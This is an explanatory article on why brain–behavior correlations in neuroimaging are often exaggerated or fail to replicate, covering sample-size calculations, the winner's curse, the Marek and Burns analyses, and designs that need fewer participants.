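In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams the same brain scans of 108 people, who had decided whether to accept gambles with an even chance of winning or losing money. Each team tested the same nine hypotheses about where brain activity tracks possible gains and losses, and answered yes or no to each. No two teams used the same sequence of analysis steps.

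For the hypothesis that activity in the lower middle part of the prefrontal cortex falls as possible losses grow, 84% of the teams found a significant effect. For three hypotheses about the amygdala, about 6% did. For the other five, between 21% and 37% did, so the result depended heavily on who did the analysis. On average, 20% of the teams disagreed with the majority, and the maximum possible is 50%.

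Before the teams applied a significance threshold, most of their brain maps agreed well, and combining the maps across teams showed consistent activity in several regions. Much of the disagreement came from turning similar maps into yes-or-no answers. Researchers who bet on the results beforehand, including members of the teams, expected more significant findings than the teams reported.

The five disputed hypotheses are worrying because a published paper usually reports one analysis, and an honest analysis of any of these hypotheses could have given either answer. Researchers who tried several analyses and stopped at the first significant one would have been much more likely to report a positive result. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers run and report several analyses of the same data, and share their unthresholded maps.

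### What preregistration can fix

In preregistration, researchers publish their hypothesis and analysis plan before they look at the data. This stops them from choosing an analysis because of its result, or at least lets readers see where they departed from the plan. Rosenblatt and colleagues also recommend settling the plan before writing any code, because leakage becomes more likely as researchers try more analyses. A useful plan for the study of selfishness would name the region or the search procedure, the blurring, the questionnaire, the rule for excluding people, and the method for dividing the data.

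A vague plan helps little, because predicting only that activity in the prefrontal cortex will correlate with selfishness leaves open hundreds of regions and most of the choices on which the 70 teams differed.

Preregistration also doesn't fix a flawed plan. If researchers announce in advance that they will search for the voxels that best track selfishness and report the correlation in those voxels, the correlation will be just as inflated as if they had never announced it. The 70 teams would still have reached different answers if each had registered and followed its own reasonable plan. Preregistration removes the bias that comes from choosing among results, but a reader still needs to know whether a different sensible plan would have led to the same conclusion.

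Researchers can explore one group's scans freely, register the region and the analysis that looked best, and then test them once in a second group of different people. This addresses the objection that researchers raise most often, that they can't register a discovery they haven't made yet. The statistician John Tukey asked, "How can an undetected criminal be put on trial?" in a line that Neufeld and colleagues quote.

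## Working out how many people a brain–behavior claim needs

Suppose researchers pick one brain region from an atlas before scanning anyone, register their analysis, and test the region once for a correlation with a trait. Their analysis isn't circular, but if the study has only 25 people and the true correlation is weak, any statistically significant correlation they find will be much stronger than the true one.

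### Why a valid study can still exaggerate

With 25 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.40, positive or negative, to be significant at the 0.05 level. (The t statistic must be at least 2.069, and 2.069/√(4.28 + 23) = 0.396.) If the true correlation is 0.06, every significant result will be more than six times as strong as the true one. A study that measures the correlation correctly, at 0.06, will report a nonsignificant result.

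Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. It arises whenever researchers, journals and readers pay more attention to significant results than to others, even if nobody tests thousands of voxels or behaves dishonestly. The same effect appeared in Yarkoni's example of ten anatomical regions, where the true correlation was much stronger.

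The exaggeration shrinks as studies include more people, because the estimate becomes less noisy and weaker correlations can reach significance. This table shows what happens when the true correlation is 0.06. The third column is the study's statistical power, the probability that it detects the effect.

| People | Smallest significant correlation | Chance of a significant result | Average exaggeration in significant results | Significant results with the wrong sign |
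|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.40 | 6% | 7.7 times | 21% |
| 100 | 0.20 | 9% | 4.0 times | 6% |
| 500 | 0.09 | 27% | 1.9 times | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 47% | 1.4 times | under 0.1% |
| 2,200 | 0.04 | 80% | 1.1 times | under 0.1% |

### Errors of magnitude and errors of sign

The last two columns show the errors that *Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) asks researchers to calculate. A Type M (magnitude) error is an overestimate of an effect's size, measured by the exaggeration ratio, the factor by which a significant estimate is likely to exceed the true value. A Type S (sign) error is a significant estimate in the wrong direction, such as a finding that selfish people respond less to winning money when they actually respond slightly more. With 25 people and a true correlation of 0.06, about one significant result in five would have the wrong sign.

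An ordinary power analysis estimates only how likely a study is to reach significance. Gelman and Carlin thought this was too narrow, since significant results from small, noisy studies can mislead. They acknowledged that the hardest part of their method is finding a realistic value for the true effect, which has to come from outside the study. Someone who finds a correlation of 0.45 in 25 people and treats it as the true value will calculate a power of 62% and see little to worry about, but if the true value is 0.06, the power was only 6%.

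Gelman seems to see the calculation more as a teaching device. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, quotes him as saying that its value is rhetorical, for designing studies and interpreting results, and reports that he would not use it in practice. This surprised Lakens, because the 2014 article recommended doing the calculation both before and after collecting data. In brain imaging, at least, the main practical obstacle, choosing a realistic effect size, is smaller than it was in 2014, because very large datasets now show roughly how strong the correlations are.

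### What three large datasets showed

Marek and his co-workers first found a significant link between brain scans and cognitive ability in 1,000 children, but they could not reproduce it in another 1,000. Marek, who recalled this in Bhandari (2022), *For accuracy, brain studies of complex behavior require thousands of people*, had thought that 1,000 children would be plenty.

To find out what had gone wrong, Marek and colleagues used three of the largest collections of brain scans:

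| Dataset | People | Ages | Resting scan per person | Reliability of connectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study | 11,874 | 9–10 | 20 minutes | 0.48 |
| Human Connectome Project | 1,200 | 22–35 | 60 minutes | 0.79 |
| UK Biobank | 35,735 | 40–69 | 6 minutes | 0.39 |

Their main analysis used 3,928 children from the ABCD Study who had at least eight minutes of data with very little head movement. For each child, they measured the thickness of the cortex and the resting connectivity between pairs of brain regions, which is the kind of measure Rosenblatt's team used. They correlated these brain measures with 41 others, including cognitive tests, mental health questionnaires and body mass index.

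This produced about 11 million correlations. Ignoring sign, the median was 0.01, and only 1% were above 0.06. The strongest one to replicate in separate data was the 0.16 mentioned earlier.

Even these small correlations include some noise. If brain and behavior were unrelated, a sample of 3,928 would still produce a median correlation of about 0.01, and the top 1% would exceed about 0.04. So the typical association can't be distinguished from zero, and some of those just above 0.06 are probably weaker than they look.

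The ABCD Study scanned children at 21 sites on different machines, which might have hidden stronger relationships. To check this, the researchers drew samples of 900 people from each dataset and compared the correlations between connectivity and cognitive ability. The top 1% of correlations exceeded 0.11 in ABCD, 0.12 in the Human Connectome Project, which used a single scanner, and 0.09 in UK Biobank. These thresholds are higher than 0.06 because smaller samples are noisier, and with 900 people noise alone would give a threshold of about 0.09.

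Effect sizes stayed about the same when the ABCD sample was expanded to 9,753 by including children who had moved more during scanning. Overall, brain activity during tasks was no more strongly associated with behavior than connectivity at rest, except for a working-memory result of 0.34 that partly reflected how well people did the task. Adjusting for family income, race and similar factors slightly weakened the strongest associations.

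Poor measurement doesn't explain the weak correlations either. In the ABCD Study, reliability was 0.48 for connectivity and 0.90 for the cognitive test. If both measures were perfectly reliable, an observed correlation of 0.06 would rise to 0.06/√(0.48 × 0.90), or about 0.09. Cortical thickness had a reliability above 0.96, and its correlations with behavior were no stronger.

Marek told Bhandari that a correlation of 0.8 between brain function and depression "doesn't pass the sniff test", because height and weight correlate at about 0.4, and altitude and temperature at about 0.3. He also said that nothing in nature has an effect size of 0.8. That is too sweeping, since two measurements of the same trait often correlate that strongly, but it is a fair warning about things as different and complicated as a brain scan and a mood.

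### What happens in samples of ordinary size

To see what smaller studies would have found, Marek and colleagues drew 1,000 random groups of children from the full sample at each of 16 sizes. With 25 people, about the median sample size for neuroimaging studies, 99% of the estimates fell within 0.52 of the correlation in the full sample. A study of that size could therefore estimate a true correlation of 0.06 as anything from about −0.46 to 0.58.

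They also showed two groups of 25 people in which the same brain measure correlated significantly with cognitive ability, but in opposite directions. The researchers picked these groups from the extremes of the 1,000 draws, so such a contradiction is possible but not typical. Still, two teams could in principle publish contradictory findings without either making a mistake.

Even with 1,000 people, studies missed between 75% and 100% of the associations that were significant in the full sample, depending on the threshold. Half of the associations they detected were at least twice as strong as in the full sample. When the researchers split the data into halves of 1,964 people, the strongest 1% of associations in one half were still overestimated by 0.07 on average.

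Marek and colleagues then asked how often a significant association in one sample was also significant, with the same sign, in another sample of the same size. At a threshold of 0.05, the rate was about 5% for samples below 500 people and 25% for samples of 1,964. The 5% is close to the 2.5% that chance would produce if there were no real effect.

Methods that combine many brain features into one prediction did better but still overestimated the link between brain and behavior. The researchers trained two kinds of model on half of the data, about 2,000 people, and tested them on the other half. The correlation between brain and behavior averaged 0.46 in the training data and 0.17 in the new data, a drop of 63%, even though the training half had many more people than most published studies. Marek and colleagues recommend that journals and funders require both correlations. A reader who sees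 only one should check which data it came from.

### How to get to 2,200 people

For each association in that top 1%, Marek and colleagues calculated that a study would need about 2,200 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it at p < 0.05. We can reproduce this with the standard formula for a correlation r:

n = ((1.96 + 0.84)/arctanh(r))² + 3

The function arctanh converts the correlation to a scale on which the noise has a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 3), whatever the true correlation is. An estimate must be at least 1.96 standard deviations from zero to be significant. For 80% of estimates to reach significance, the true value must be 0.84 standard deviations beyond that threshold. For r = 0.06, arctanh(r) is 0.0601, and the formula gives just under 2,200 people.

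A search of the whole brain needs a stricter threshold, which means replacing 1.96 with a larger number. The ABCD analysis covered 77,421 connections, so a Bonferroni correction requires about 4.98 standard deviations. The formula then gives about 9,400 people, close to the 9,500 that Marek and colleagues report. Here are the sample sizes for other correlations, again with 80% power:

| True correlation | One test at p < 0.05 | Correction for 77,421 tests |
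|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 300 | 1,300 |
| 0.10 | 780 | 3,400 |
| 0.06 | 2,200 | 9,400 |
| 0.03 | 8,700 | 37,600 |
| 0.01 | 78,500 | 338,500 |

Halving the correlation roughly quadruples the number of people needed. Scanning can cost $1,000 an hour, so even one hour each for 2,200 people would cost about $2.2 million.

### Why stricter thresholds made replication less likely

Marek and colleagues found that correcting for multiple comparisons, which is meant to make findings more trustworthy, made them less likely to replicate. This happens because a replication usually has to pass the same threshold as the original, and few real effects pass it in an underpowered study.

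If the true correlation is 0.06, a study of 1,964 people has a 76% chance of detecting it at p < 0.05, so a second study of the same size will usually replicate a significant result. At p < 0.0000001, the strictest threshold in the paper, a correlation must reach about 0.12, twice the true value, to be significant. Each study has about a 0.4% chance of finding one that large, so if one does, the other will almost certainly fail to confirm it.

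With 25 people, the strict threshold for 100,000 voxels requires a correlation of about 0.85. Some of the correlations that Vul and colleagues found implausible were this high. An underpowered study that corrects properly can therefore report only very large correlations. Strict correction isn't a mistake, but it needs large samples. With small ones, researchers must choose between many false findings and a few real ones that they greatly exaggerate.

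A brain-wide association study (BWAS) relates differences between people's brains to differences in their abilities, behavior or symptoms. In small samples, the most exaggerated effects are the most likely to be significant and so to be published. Other researchers then use the published effect sizes to decide how many people to scan, and they scan too few. Marek and colleagues call this the underpowered BWAS paradox.

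### A bias in the resampling

Marek and colleagues may have underestimated how many people a brain–behavior study needs. Burns, Fracasso and Rousselet (2025) showed in *Bias in data-driven replicability analysis of univariate brain-wide association studies* that part of the method Marek's team used makes replication look easier than it is.

To estimate power, Marek and colleagues treated their large sample as the whole population. They found the associations that were significant in the full sample, drew new samples from the same people, and counted how often those associations were significant again. Burns and colleagues applied this procedure to random numbers, simulating 1,000 people with 1,225 brain connections and one behavioral score unrelated to any of them. With no real effects, a significant result should recur 5% of the time, but the procedure estimated power at 63% when the resamples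 were as large as the original sample.

The strongest correlation in their random data was 0.11. With 1,000 people, a correlation of at least 0.062 is significant, and chance moves estimates up or down by about 0.032. Each resample comes from the same 1,000 people, whose scores happen to be correlated, so its correlation varies around 0.11 and will be significant about 94% of the time. A new group from the real population would have a correlation near zero.

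This is the same error as double dipping. Noise in the full sample influenced which associations counted as real, and the resamples contained the same noise. The error appears in one of the best-known critiques of inflated effects, where it made small brain–behavior effects look easier to replicate than they are. The real situation is therefore worse than Marek and colleagues described.

Burns and colleagues then added 500 true associations to the simulation, among 54,778 false ones. The procedure overestimated power when the full sample was too small to detect the true effects reliably, and slightly underestimated it when the full sample was large enough. The bias mostly disappeared when the resamples were no larger than about 10% of the full sample.

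The published results show a sign of the same problem. Marek and colleagues estimated a power of about 68%, with correction for multiple comparisons, using all 3,928 children in the ABCD sample. They found a power of about 1% when they drew 4,000 people from the 32,572 in UK Biobank, which is close to the 10% limit. Burns and colleagues conclude that most of the 68% is bias. They think the largest effects may well replicate with 4,000 people, but average univariate effects need tens of thousands.

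The criticism affects some results more than others. The figures of 2,200 and 9,500 people come from a formula, not resampling, and the range of 0.52 either way comes from samples of 25, far below the 10% limit. The 25% replication rate at 1,964 people is more doubtful. Marek and colleagues compared two separate halves of the data, which should help, but they also resampled within each half. When Burns and colleagues put random numbers through their own version of the replication analysis, more than 10% of the results "replicated" at p < 0.05. The real improvement from 500 to 1,964 people may therefore be smaller than it appears.

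The two papers also partly address different questions. The figure of 2,200 people is for a correlation of 0.06, near the top of the range, while Burns and colleagues describe typical associations. In the table of sample sizes, a correlation of 0.03 needs 8,700 people for a single test and 37,600 with correction. Marek and colleagues do not seem to have replied in print.

Noble, Shearer and colleagues (2026), in the preprint *Effect sizes in human functional neuroimaging*, analyzed 63 studies from seven datasets with a total of 52,979 people. Noise spreads out the estimated effects across the brain, and the spread narrows as samples grow. The researchers used this pattern to estimate how wide the spread would be without noise. They calculated that detecting more than half of the effects for psychological measures would take over 16,000 people, even without correction for multiple comparisons.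 For physical characteristics such as age and body mass index, it would take over 2,000. They didn't use Marek's procedure or his assumption about the size of the effects, so their agreement with Burns and colleagues is good evidence that the larger numbers are closer to the truth.

### Repeating published studies

Besides using simulations to estimate how often findings should fail, researchers have repeated particular studies. In *A purely confirmatory replication study of structural brain-behavior correlations*, Boekel, Wagenmakers and colleagues (2015) tried to reproduce 17 correlations from five studies of brain structure. One study had found that people with more gray matter in certain regions had more Facebook friends. Others had linked brain structure to distractibility, attention, and how readily people seek rewards.

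Boekel's team tested 36 psychology students. Before looking at the data, they published their analysis plan and sent it to the original researchers, who agreed to it. The original researchers also supplied the exact outlines of the brain regions they had used, so Boekel's team could run one test per correlation instead of searching the brain.

The team measured the evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how likely the data are under two hypotheses. A Bayes factor of 5 in favor of no correlation means the data are five times as likely if there is no correlation as if there is one in the predicted direction. For 16 of the 17 correlations, the Bayes factor favored no correlation. The exception was a link between the size of people's real-world social networks and the right amygdala, and the evidence for it was weak.

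The most striking failure to replicate was in a study of how flexibly people trade speed for accuracy. The correlation was 0.93 in the original nine people and 0.03 in the replication's 31. With nine people, only a correlation of about 0.67 or more is significant, so any published estimate was bound to be high. The replication team later found an error in its processing of the diffusion scans, which trace the brain's wiring, and recalculated five of the 17 correlations, including this one, so 0.03 is no longer the correct figure. *Corrigendum to “A purely confirmatory replication study of structural brain-behavior correlations”* (2017) reports that the conclusions did not change.

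The other 12 correlations are a better guide. Their average strength was 0.28 in the original studies and 0.11 in the replication, counting results in the wrong direction as negative. In the replication, ten of the 12 were in the predicted direction, and ten were weaker than the originals. The original studies seem more likely to have exaggerated real correlations than to have found 12 that don't exist.

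A sample of 36 is also too small to settle the matter. With a one-sided test, it gives about a 68% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.35 and about a 19% chance of detecting one of 0.13, the weakest of the original results. By Boekel and colleagues' classification, the evidence on eight of the 12 correlations was anecdotal, meaning a Bayes factor below 3 in either direction. They acknowledged that three of the attention results were about as strong as in the original study and might have replicated with more people. The findings that "failed to replicate" therefore include some that now look doubtful and some that the new study was too small to check.

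Later studies with larger samples support the pessimistic reading. *Empirical examination of the replicability of associations* (Kharabian Masouleh, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2019) found that links between gray matter volume and standard psychological tests were uncommon in healthy adults. A follow-up, *Empirical facts from search for replicable associations*, found a similar result for cortical thickness in a different dataset. Few associations were significant, very few of those replicated, and the replication rate was lower in smaller samples. Running the same analysis on age gave results that supported the method, so the failures are hard to blame on bad scans or weak statistics.

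### Childhood maltreatment, gray matter and depression

Many studies have reported that adults who were abused or neglected as children have less gray matter in regions such as the hippocampus and amygdala. Some researchers believe this difference helps explain why maltreatment raises the risk of depression. In *Gray matter correlates of childhood maltreatment lack replicability*, Goltermann, Winter and colleagues (2025) tested for this difference in brain scans of 3,225 adults from three German groups, of whom 1,327 had been diagnosed with depression at some point.

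The three groups had 1,752, 916 and 557 people, who all completed the same questionnaire about their childhoods. The researchers prepared the scans in the same way and ran 18 versions of the analysis, covering different types of maltreatment, severe cases only, and people with and without depression. In each version they looked for voxels where more maltreatment went with less gray matter, then checked whether those voxels were the same in each group.

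At an uncorrected threshold of p < 0.001, no voxel was significant in all three groups in any of the 18 versions. The largest overlap between any two groups was three voxels. At the looser threshold of p < 0.01, a few voxels were significant in all three groups, but no more than chance would produce.

However, almost every version of the analysis found something in at least one group. Goltermann and colleagues point out that any of these results could easily have become a published paper, and that their own research team had published findings of this kind from smaller samples. A reader who saw only one group's results could not have known that the results from the other two groups disagreed with them.

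When the researchers combined all three groups without accounting for depression, they found 5,122 voxels where maltreatment was associated with less gray matter. None remained after they accounted for depression. People who were maltreated are more likely to have been depressed, and the voxels largely overlapped with ones the same team had previously linked to depression. Much of the apparent effect of maltreatment may therefore have been due to depression, or to something associated with it.

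People with depression reported more severe maltreatment than people without it, in every group and for every type of maltreatment. In an earlier study of the same groups, the researchers used a similar approach and found that the link between depression and reduced gray matter replicated. The questionnaire and the scans could evidently each detect a real relationship, which makes the failure to find a replicable relationship between them more informative.

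The study still can't show that maltreatment has no effect on the brain. The questionnaire relied on memories of childhood and didn't ask when the maltreatment happened. If maltreatment changes the brain and this leads to depression, accounting for depression would remove part of the effect the researchers were looking for. Requiring significance in all three groups also makes small effects easy to miss. If maltreatment explained 1% of the variation at a voxel, that voxel would pass p < 0.001 in all three groups only about 10% of the time, so one voxel's failure to pass is weak evidence against an effect. But if many thousands of voxels had effects of that size, some of them should have passed in all three.

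### Sample sizes in current research

Researchers have known about these problems for years, but most still scan too few people. *Brain Association Studies in 2024* (Wacker, Paul and Scharfenecker, 2026) reviewed 515 studies from that year that related psychological differences between people to brain measures. The median study had 101 people. Among the 399 studies that appeared to have collected new data, the median was 80, enough to detect a correlation of 0.30 with 80% power. Only two of the 399 had enough people to detect a correlation of 0.10.

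Even so, 96% of the 515 studies reported at least one significant association. If the true correlation were 0.10, a single test with 101 people would be significant about 17% of the time. Most studies run many tests, so they can easily get at least one significant result. A correlation has to reach about 0.20 to be significant in a sample of 101, so many of the reported associations are probably overestimated or false.

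Only 26 of the studies were preregistered. Of these, 81% reported a significant association, but only 46% reported one that had been predicted. The preregistered studies had no more people than the others, so preregistration had not solved the problem of sample size.

### Applying the check to a correlation with selfishness

A hypothetical study of 40 people reports a correlation of 0.45 between selfishness and one brain region's response to winning money. The researchers chose the region from an atlas and registered their analysis, and p is 0.004, so the study passes the earlier checks. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.16 to 0.67, so the true correlation could still be weak.

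With 40 people, a correlation must reach 0.31 to be significant. The next step is to choose a plausible true correlation from outside the study. An optimistic choice is 0.16, the strongest replicated correlation for a single brain feature in Marek's analysis. If the true correlation is 0.16, the study had about a 16% chance of reaching significance, and a significant result would exaggerate the correlation by a factor of 2.4 on average. If it is 0.06, the exaggeration is about sixfold, and roughly 15% of significant results would have the wrong sign.

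The 0.45 could still be correct, because a well-chosen task might produce a stronger relationship than these benchmarks, but it should not be used to plan the next study. A power analysis based on 0.45 gives a sample of about 36 people. If the true correlation is 0.16, a replication that small would probably fail, and we would learn almost nothing from the failure. A sample of about 300 would have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

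## Designs that need fewer people

The requirement for thousands of people comes from studies that scan a cross-section of the population and correlate a trait with one brain feature at a time. Marek and colleagues did not extend it to all brain imaging. They found that 25 people were enough to map the average layout of the brain's networks, and they expected small studies to remain essential for rare conditions, where nobody can recruit thousands of patients.

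To test claims about traits with fewer people, researchers have proposed combining many brain features, choosing participants more carefully, and scanning each person for longer. Comparing each person with themselves instead of with other people reduces the number of participants needed much further, but it changes what the result means.

### Predicting a trait from the whole brain

Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023) argued in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes* that a few hundred people can be enough if a model combines many brain features. They used the resting connectivity of 1,003 young adults from the Human Connectome Project to predict five cognitive measures and, for reference, age. They repeatedly drew discovery and replication samples to find the smallest size that gave an 80% chance of success.

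They first tried the algorithm that Marek's team had used. They then tried ridge regression on connections adjusted for activity in the rest of the brain. Ridge regression keeps any one connection from having too much weight.

| Measure | People needed, Marek's algorithm | People needed, ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| Age, cognitive ability, fluid intelligence | Under 500 | 75–150 |
| Episodic memory, cognitive flexibility | Over 500 | Under 400 |
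| Inhibition | Over 500 | Over 500 for 80% power |

These numbers count only the discovery sample, and the replication needs the same number of people. They are lower than Marek's because models that combine features have larger effects than single features. Spisak and colleagues calculate that a replication needs 801 people if a model explains 1% of the variance in a trait, and 399 if it explains 2%. A single feature with a correlation of 0.06 explains only 0.36%.

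Marek's team replied in *Reply to: Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes* (Tervo-Clemmens, Marek and colleagues, 2023). They ran the ridge-regression code on the ABCD Study to predict 32 cognitive and mental health measures, first from connectivity and then from cortical thickness, making 64 predictions in total. With 1,000 people in the discovery sample, 31% of the predictions replicated, compared with 14% with 500 people and none with 75. The prediction of cognitive ability from connectivity did best. It replicated with 200 people in each sample, but its accuracy was about 40% lower than in the Human Connectome Project.

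The Human Connectome Project's longer scans and single scanner favor the first result. The five cognitive measures Spisak's team chose correlate with one another at 0.37 on average, so their successes are not independent. Spisak and colleagues warned against generalizing from a few measures in one good dataset. But some of the 64 predictions may have failed because the brain measure and the trait are unrelated, in which case no sample would be large enough.

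Together, the two papers suggest that a few hundred people can be enough to predict general cognitive ability, but they give little reason to expect the same for scores on a selfishness questionnaire.

### The dispute over cross-validation

The teams also disagreed about the drop in accuracy that Marek's team had found between training data and new people. Spisak and colleagues objected that a training correlation is not a valid effect size. When they shuffled the outcomes so that there was nothing to predict, the training correlation was still about 0.5, while the cross-validated one showed no systematic bias. They argued that an estimate cross-validated within the discovery sample doesn't shrink on average in the replication.

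Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues answered that a cross-validated score already comes from people outside the training data, so it estimates the same thing as the replication score and the two are bound to agree. The ridge models' fit to their own training data was just as misleading as the original models' fit.

Both points are correct, and the practical question is whether published studies report unbiased cross-validated scores. Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues found that published correlations mostly range from 0.25 to 0.9 and fall as samples grow, which resembles the pattern for training data. This suggests that many are inflated, but it doesn't show whether the cause is faulty cross-validation or a preference for publishing high scores.

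Small samples can also make a score too low, even when the analysis isn't circular, because a model trained on few people predicts less well than one trained on many. Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues simulated 1,000 studies at each of several sizes. The average correlation across many small studies was right when each study tested a single connection, but too low when the studies were multivariate. Combining small studies later therefore doesn't replace running a large one.

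Spisak's team worried that demanding large samples would discourage new ideas. But small studies also use resources that could go to larger ones. Wacker and colleagues estimated that, in research published in 2024, the resources behind the 318 smallest new samples, each with 141 people or fewer, could have supported 63 samples of 343 people. Each larger sample would have had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.15.

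Multivariate prediction also loses most of the information about location in the brain. *Feature selection leads to divergent neurobiological interpretations of brain-based machine learning biomarkers* describes models built from ten non-overlapping sets of brain features. In a separate dataset, the model built from the first set predicted executive function with a correlation of 0.14, and the model from the ninth set did so with a correlation of 0.13. Someone who saw only the first model might conclude that only its features mattered.

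### Why planned studies find half of what they expect

The underpowered BWAS paradox implies that researchers who base their sample size on a published effect will scan too few people. Noble, Shearer and colleagues (2026) measured the consequences in *The Hidden Landscape of Missed Effects in Human Functional Neuroimaging*, using the same 63 studies that gave the estimate of 16,000 people for psychological measures.

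Cohen's d measures an effect as the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. A d of 0.2, which researchers conventionally call small, is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.1. More than 99% of the effects for psychological measures had a d below 0.2, as did 95% of those for physical characteristics. Tasks had larger effects, and nearly a quarter of their effects on connectivity exceeded 0.2.

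Noble and colleagues then simulated researchers who planned a study using the largest significant effect in an earlier one, the smallest significant effect, or the average effect in a pilot. At typical sample sizes, the planned studies detected roughly half of the effects the researchers expected. Even with a pilot of 50 people and a main study of several hundred, they missed at least a quarter of the expected effects in every category except task connectivity. Studies planned using corrected effects detected at least as many effects as expected.

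Noble and colleagues also report that groups with fewer than 50 people can detect some whole-brain effects, while detecting a typical effect in one place takes more than 1,000. They estimate that 25 people or fewer are enough for tasks and physical characteristics, but that psychological measures, the relevant category for claims about traits, need up to 100.

The figure of 100 is probably too optimistic for a new study of a trait. For psychological measures, the combined effect was a d of about 0.66, or a correlation of 0.31, which about 80 people are enough to detect by the standard formula. But that formula applies only if researchers already know how to weight the brain features. Noble and colleagues compressed each person's scan into one summary component for every 50 people in the sample, so a study of 5,000 people had 100 components, while a study of 100 would have two and therefore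 a much cruder model. They also don't describe testing the weights on held-out people.

Direct tests are less encouraging. *From maps to models* describes repeated small studies that used brain activity during tasks to predict differences between people. For most tasks and measures, power was well below 80% even with 100 people. The exceptions in the Human Connectome Project were a language task, which reached 80% for 6 of 24 measures, and a working-memory task, which reached it for 5. Canonical correlation analysis, one of the methods Noble's team used, is also prone to overfitting, so *Limited generalizability of multivariate brain-based dimensions of child psychiatric symptoms* tested its ABCD results on a separate group of children.

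### Choosing whom to scan

A correlation depends on how much the people in a study differ. If everyone is about equally selfish, most of the variation in their brain responses is noise. If half are very selfish and half very generous, the noise is the same but selfishness accounts for more of the variation.

In *Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies*, Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues (2024) used UK Biobank data to relate age to total gray matter volume. When most of the sample was near the middle of the age range, they needed about 200 people for an 80% chance that two studies would both find the link. When they sampled mostly the youngest and oldest, they needed fewer than 100.

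They then tried sampling the extremes with cognitive scores, mental health ratings, and other measures in the ABCD Study. This strengthened 72% of the associations. For more than half, the effect size grew by a factor of at least 1.4, and the number of people needed fell by a factor of at least 1.8. Detecting a correlation that rises from 0.10 to 0.14 takes about 400 people instead of 780. Detecting one that rises from 0.06 to 0.084 still takes about 1,100.

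Researchers can scan fewer people by choosing those with extreme scores. For example, they could give an online questionnaire to 2,000 people and scan only the 100 most selfish and the 100 most generous. Because they choose these people before seeing any brain scans, the choice can't favor voxels that match the trait by chance. But the resulting correlation overstates how well the signal distinguishes ordinary people. Fiedler listed this practice among the ways researchers inflate results, and whether it misleads depends on how they report it. Kang and colleagues point out that researchers can correct the overstatement by weighting each person according to how common their score is in the population. Sampling extremes can also miss a relationship that rises and then falls, because people at both ends would have similar signals.

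Scanning people more than once can help or hurt, depending on the case. Across 63 datasets, the average effect of age on gray matter was almost five times as large in studies that followed people over time as in studies that scanned each person once. In one aging dataset, a second scan raised the effect size by 156%, and further scans added little.

However, adding later scans weakened many of the links between cognitive scores and brain structure in the ABCD Study. A child's test score can change from one visit to the next because of a bad night's sleep, but the amount of gray matter doesn't change with it. The usual statistical models assume that differences between children and changes within a child have the same relationship with the brain, so they average a real effect with one near zero. Kang and colleagues recommend estimating the two effects separately, which removed most of the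 problem.

### Scanning each person for longer

A longer scan measures each person's connectivity more reliably, which raises the limit on the correlation a study can observe. *Longer scans boost prediction and cut costs in brain-wide association studies* (Ooi, Orban and colleagues, 2025) tested how far longer scans can replace extra people. In the Human Connectome Project, prediction accuracy for cognitive ability (the correlation between predicted and actual scores) was 0.33 with 200 people scanned for 14 minutes each. It rose to 0.40 with 200 people scanned for 58 minutes each, and to 0.45 with 700 people scanned for 14 minutes each.

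Their model shows why adding people eventually helps more than lengthening scans. With N people scanned for T minutes each, the uncertainty in a prediction is a/N + b/(N × T), where a and b depend on the trait and the data. If a is 1 and b is 20, 200 people with 10 minutes each give 0.005 + 0.010 = 0.015. Doubling the scan time reduces this to 0.010, while doubling the number of people reduces it to 0.0075. With 200 people, the total can't fall below 0.005, however long the scans are.

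Each new person costs money to recruit and test, as well as to scan. Ooi and colleagues compared 108 combinations of dataset, cost, and target accuracy, and found that 30-minute scans were the cheapest on average, costing 22% less than 10-minute scans for the same accuracy. If scanning costs $500 an hour and each person adds $500 in other costs, the best use of $1 million is to scan about 1,270 people for 34.5 minutes each. If the other costs are $5,000 per person, it is to scan about 160 people for 159 minutes each.

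Even with longer scans, small studies are inadequate. With 30-minute scans, reaching 80% of the best possible accuracy takes about 900 people, and reaching 90% takes about 2,500. The best possible accuracy may itself be low. Of the 59 measures in the Human Connectome Project, 30 never reached a prediction accuracy above 0.1.

### Comparing each person with themselves

People's brain signals differ for many reasons unrelated to the mental process under study, such as blood flow, anatomy, and how much coffee they drink. Comparing one person's signal in two conditions cancels whatever stays the same in both.

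Suppose the signal in a region has a standard deviation of 10 units across people, and winning money raises the signal by 2 units on average. If one group wins money and a different group doesn't, the effect size is 2/10, or 0.2, and the study needs about 390 people in each group. If everyone is measured both with and without winning money, only the variation in the change matters. If the change has a standard deviation of 2.5, the effect size is 2/2.5, or 0.8, and 15 people are enough.

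Spisak and colleagues cite a brain signature of physical pain that Wager helped to develop. The team trained it on 20 people, and in 20 independent studies with more than 600 people it had an effect size of 2.3, more than ten times the conventional threshold for a small effect. Researchers can produce pain on demand, for example by applying heat, and the resulting change in the brain is much larger than the difference between the brains of two healthy people with slightly different personalities.

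Lesions, brain stimulation, drugs and surgery can have large effects for the same reason. When researchers control the change, as they do with stimulation, they can also conclude that it caused the difference in behavior, which they can't do from a correlation with a trait. Lesions are harder to interpret because researchers don't choose where illness or injury damages the brain, and the damage usually affects neighboring tissue.

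Researchers can scan each person for many hours, which gives a precise map of that person's brain, and treat each additional participant as a replication. If five out of five people show an effect, and the test in each person is reliable, we can be 95% confident that at least 55% of the population would show it, but not that everyone would. If only 55% would, the chance of seeing it in all five people is 0.55⁵, or about 5%.

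These designs reveal little about why people differ. If winning money raises the signal by 2 units in everyone, a study will detect the effect easily, but the response can't correlate with selfishness because it is the same in selfish and generous people. Researchers need fewer people to detect a more uniform effect, but the effect is also less useful for comparing people. Inhibition, the measure that did worst in Spisak's analysis, came from a task with low reliability for comparing people.

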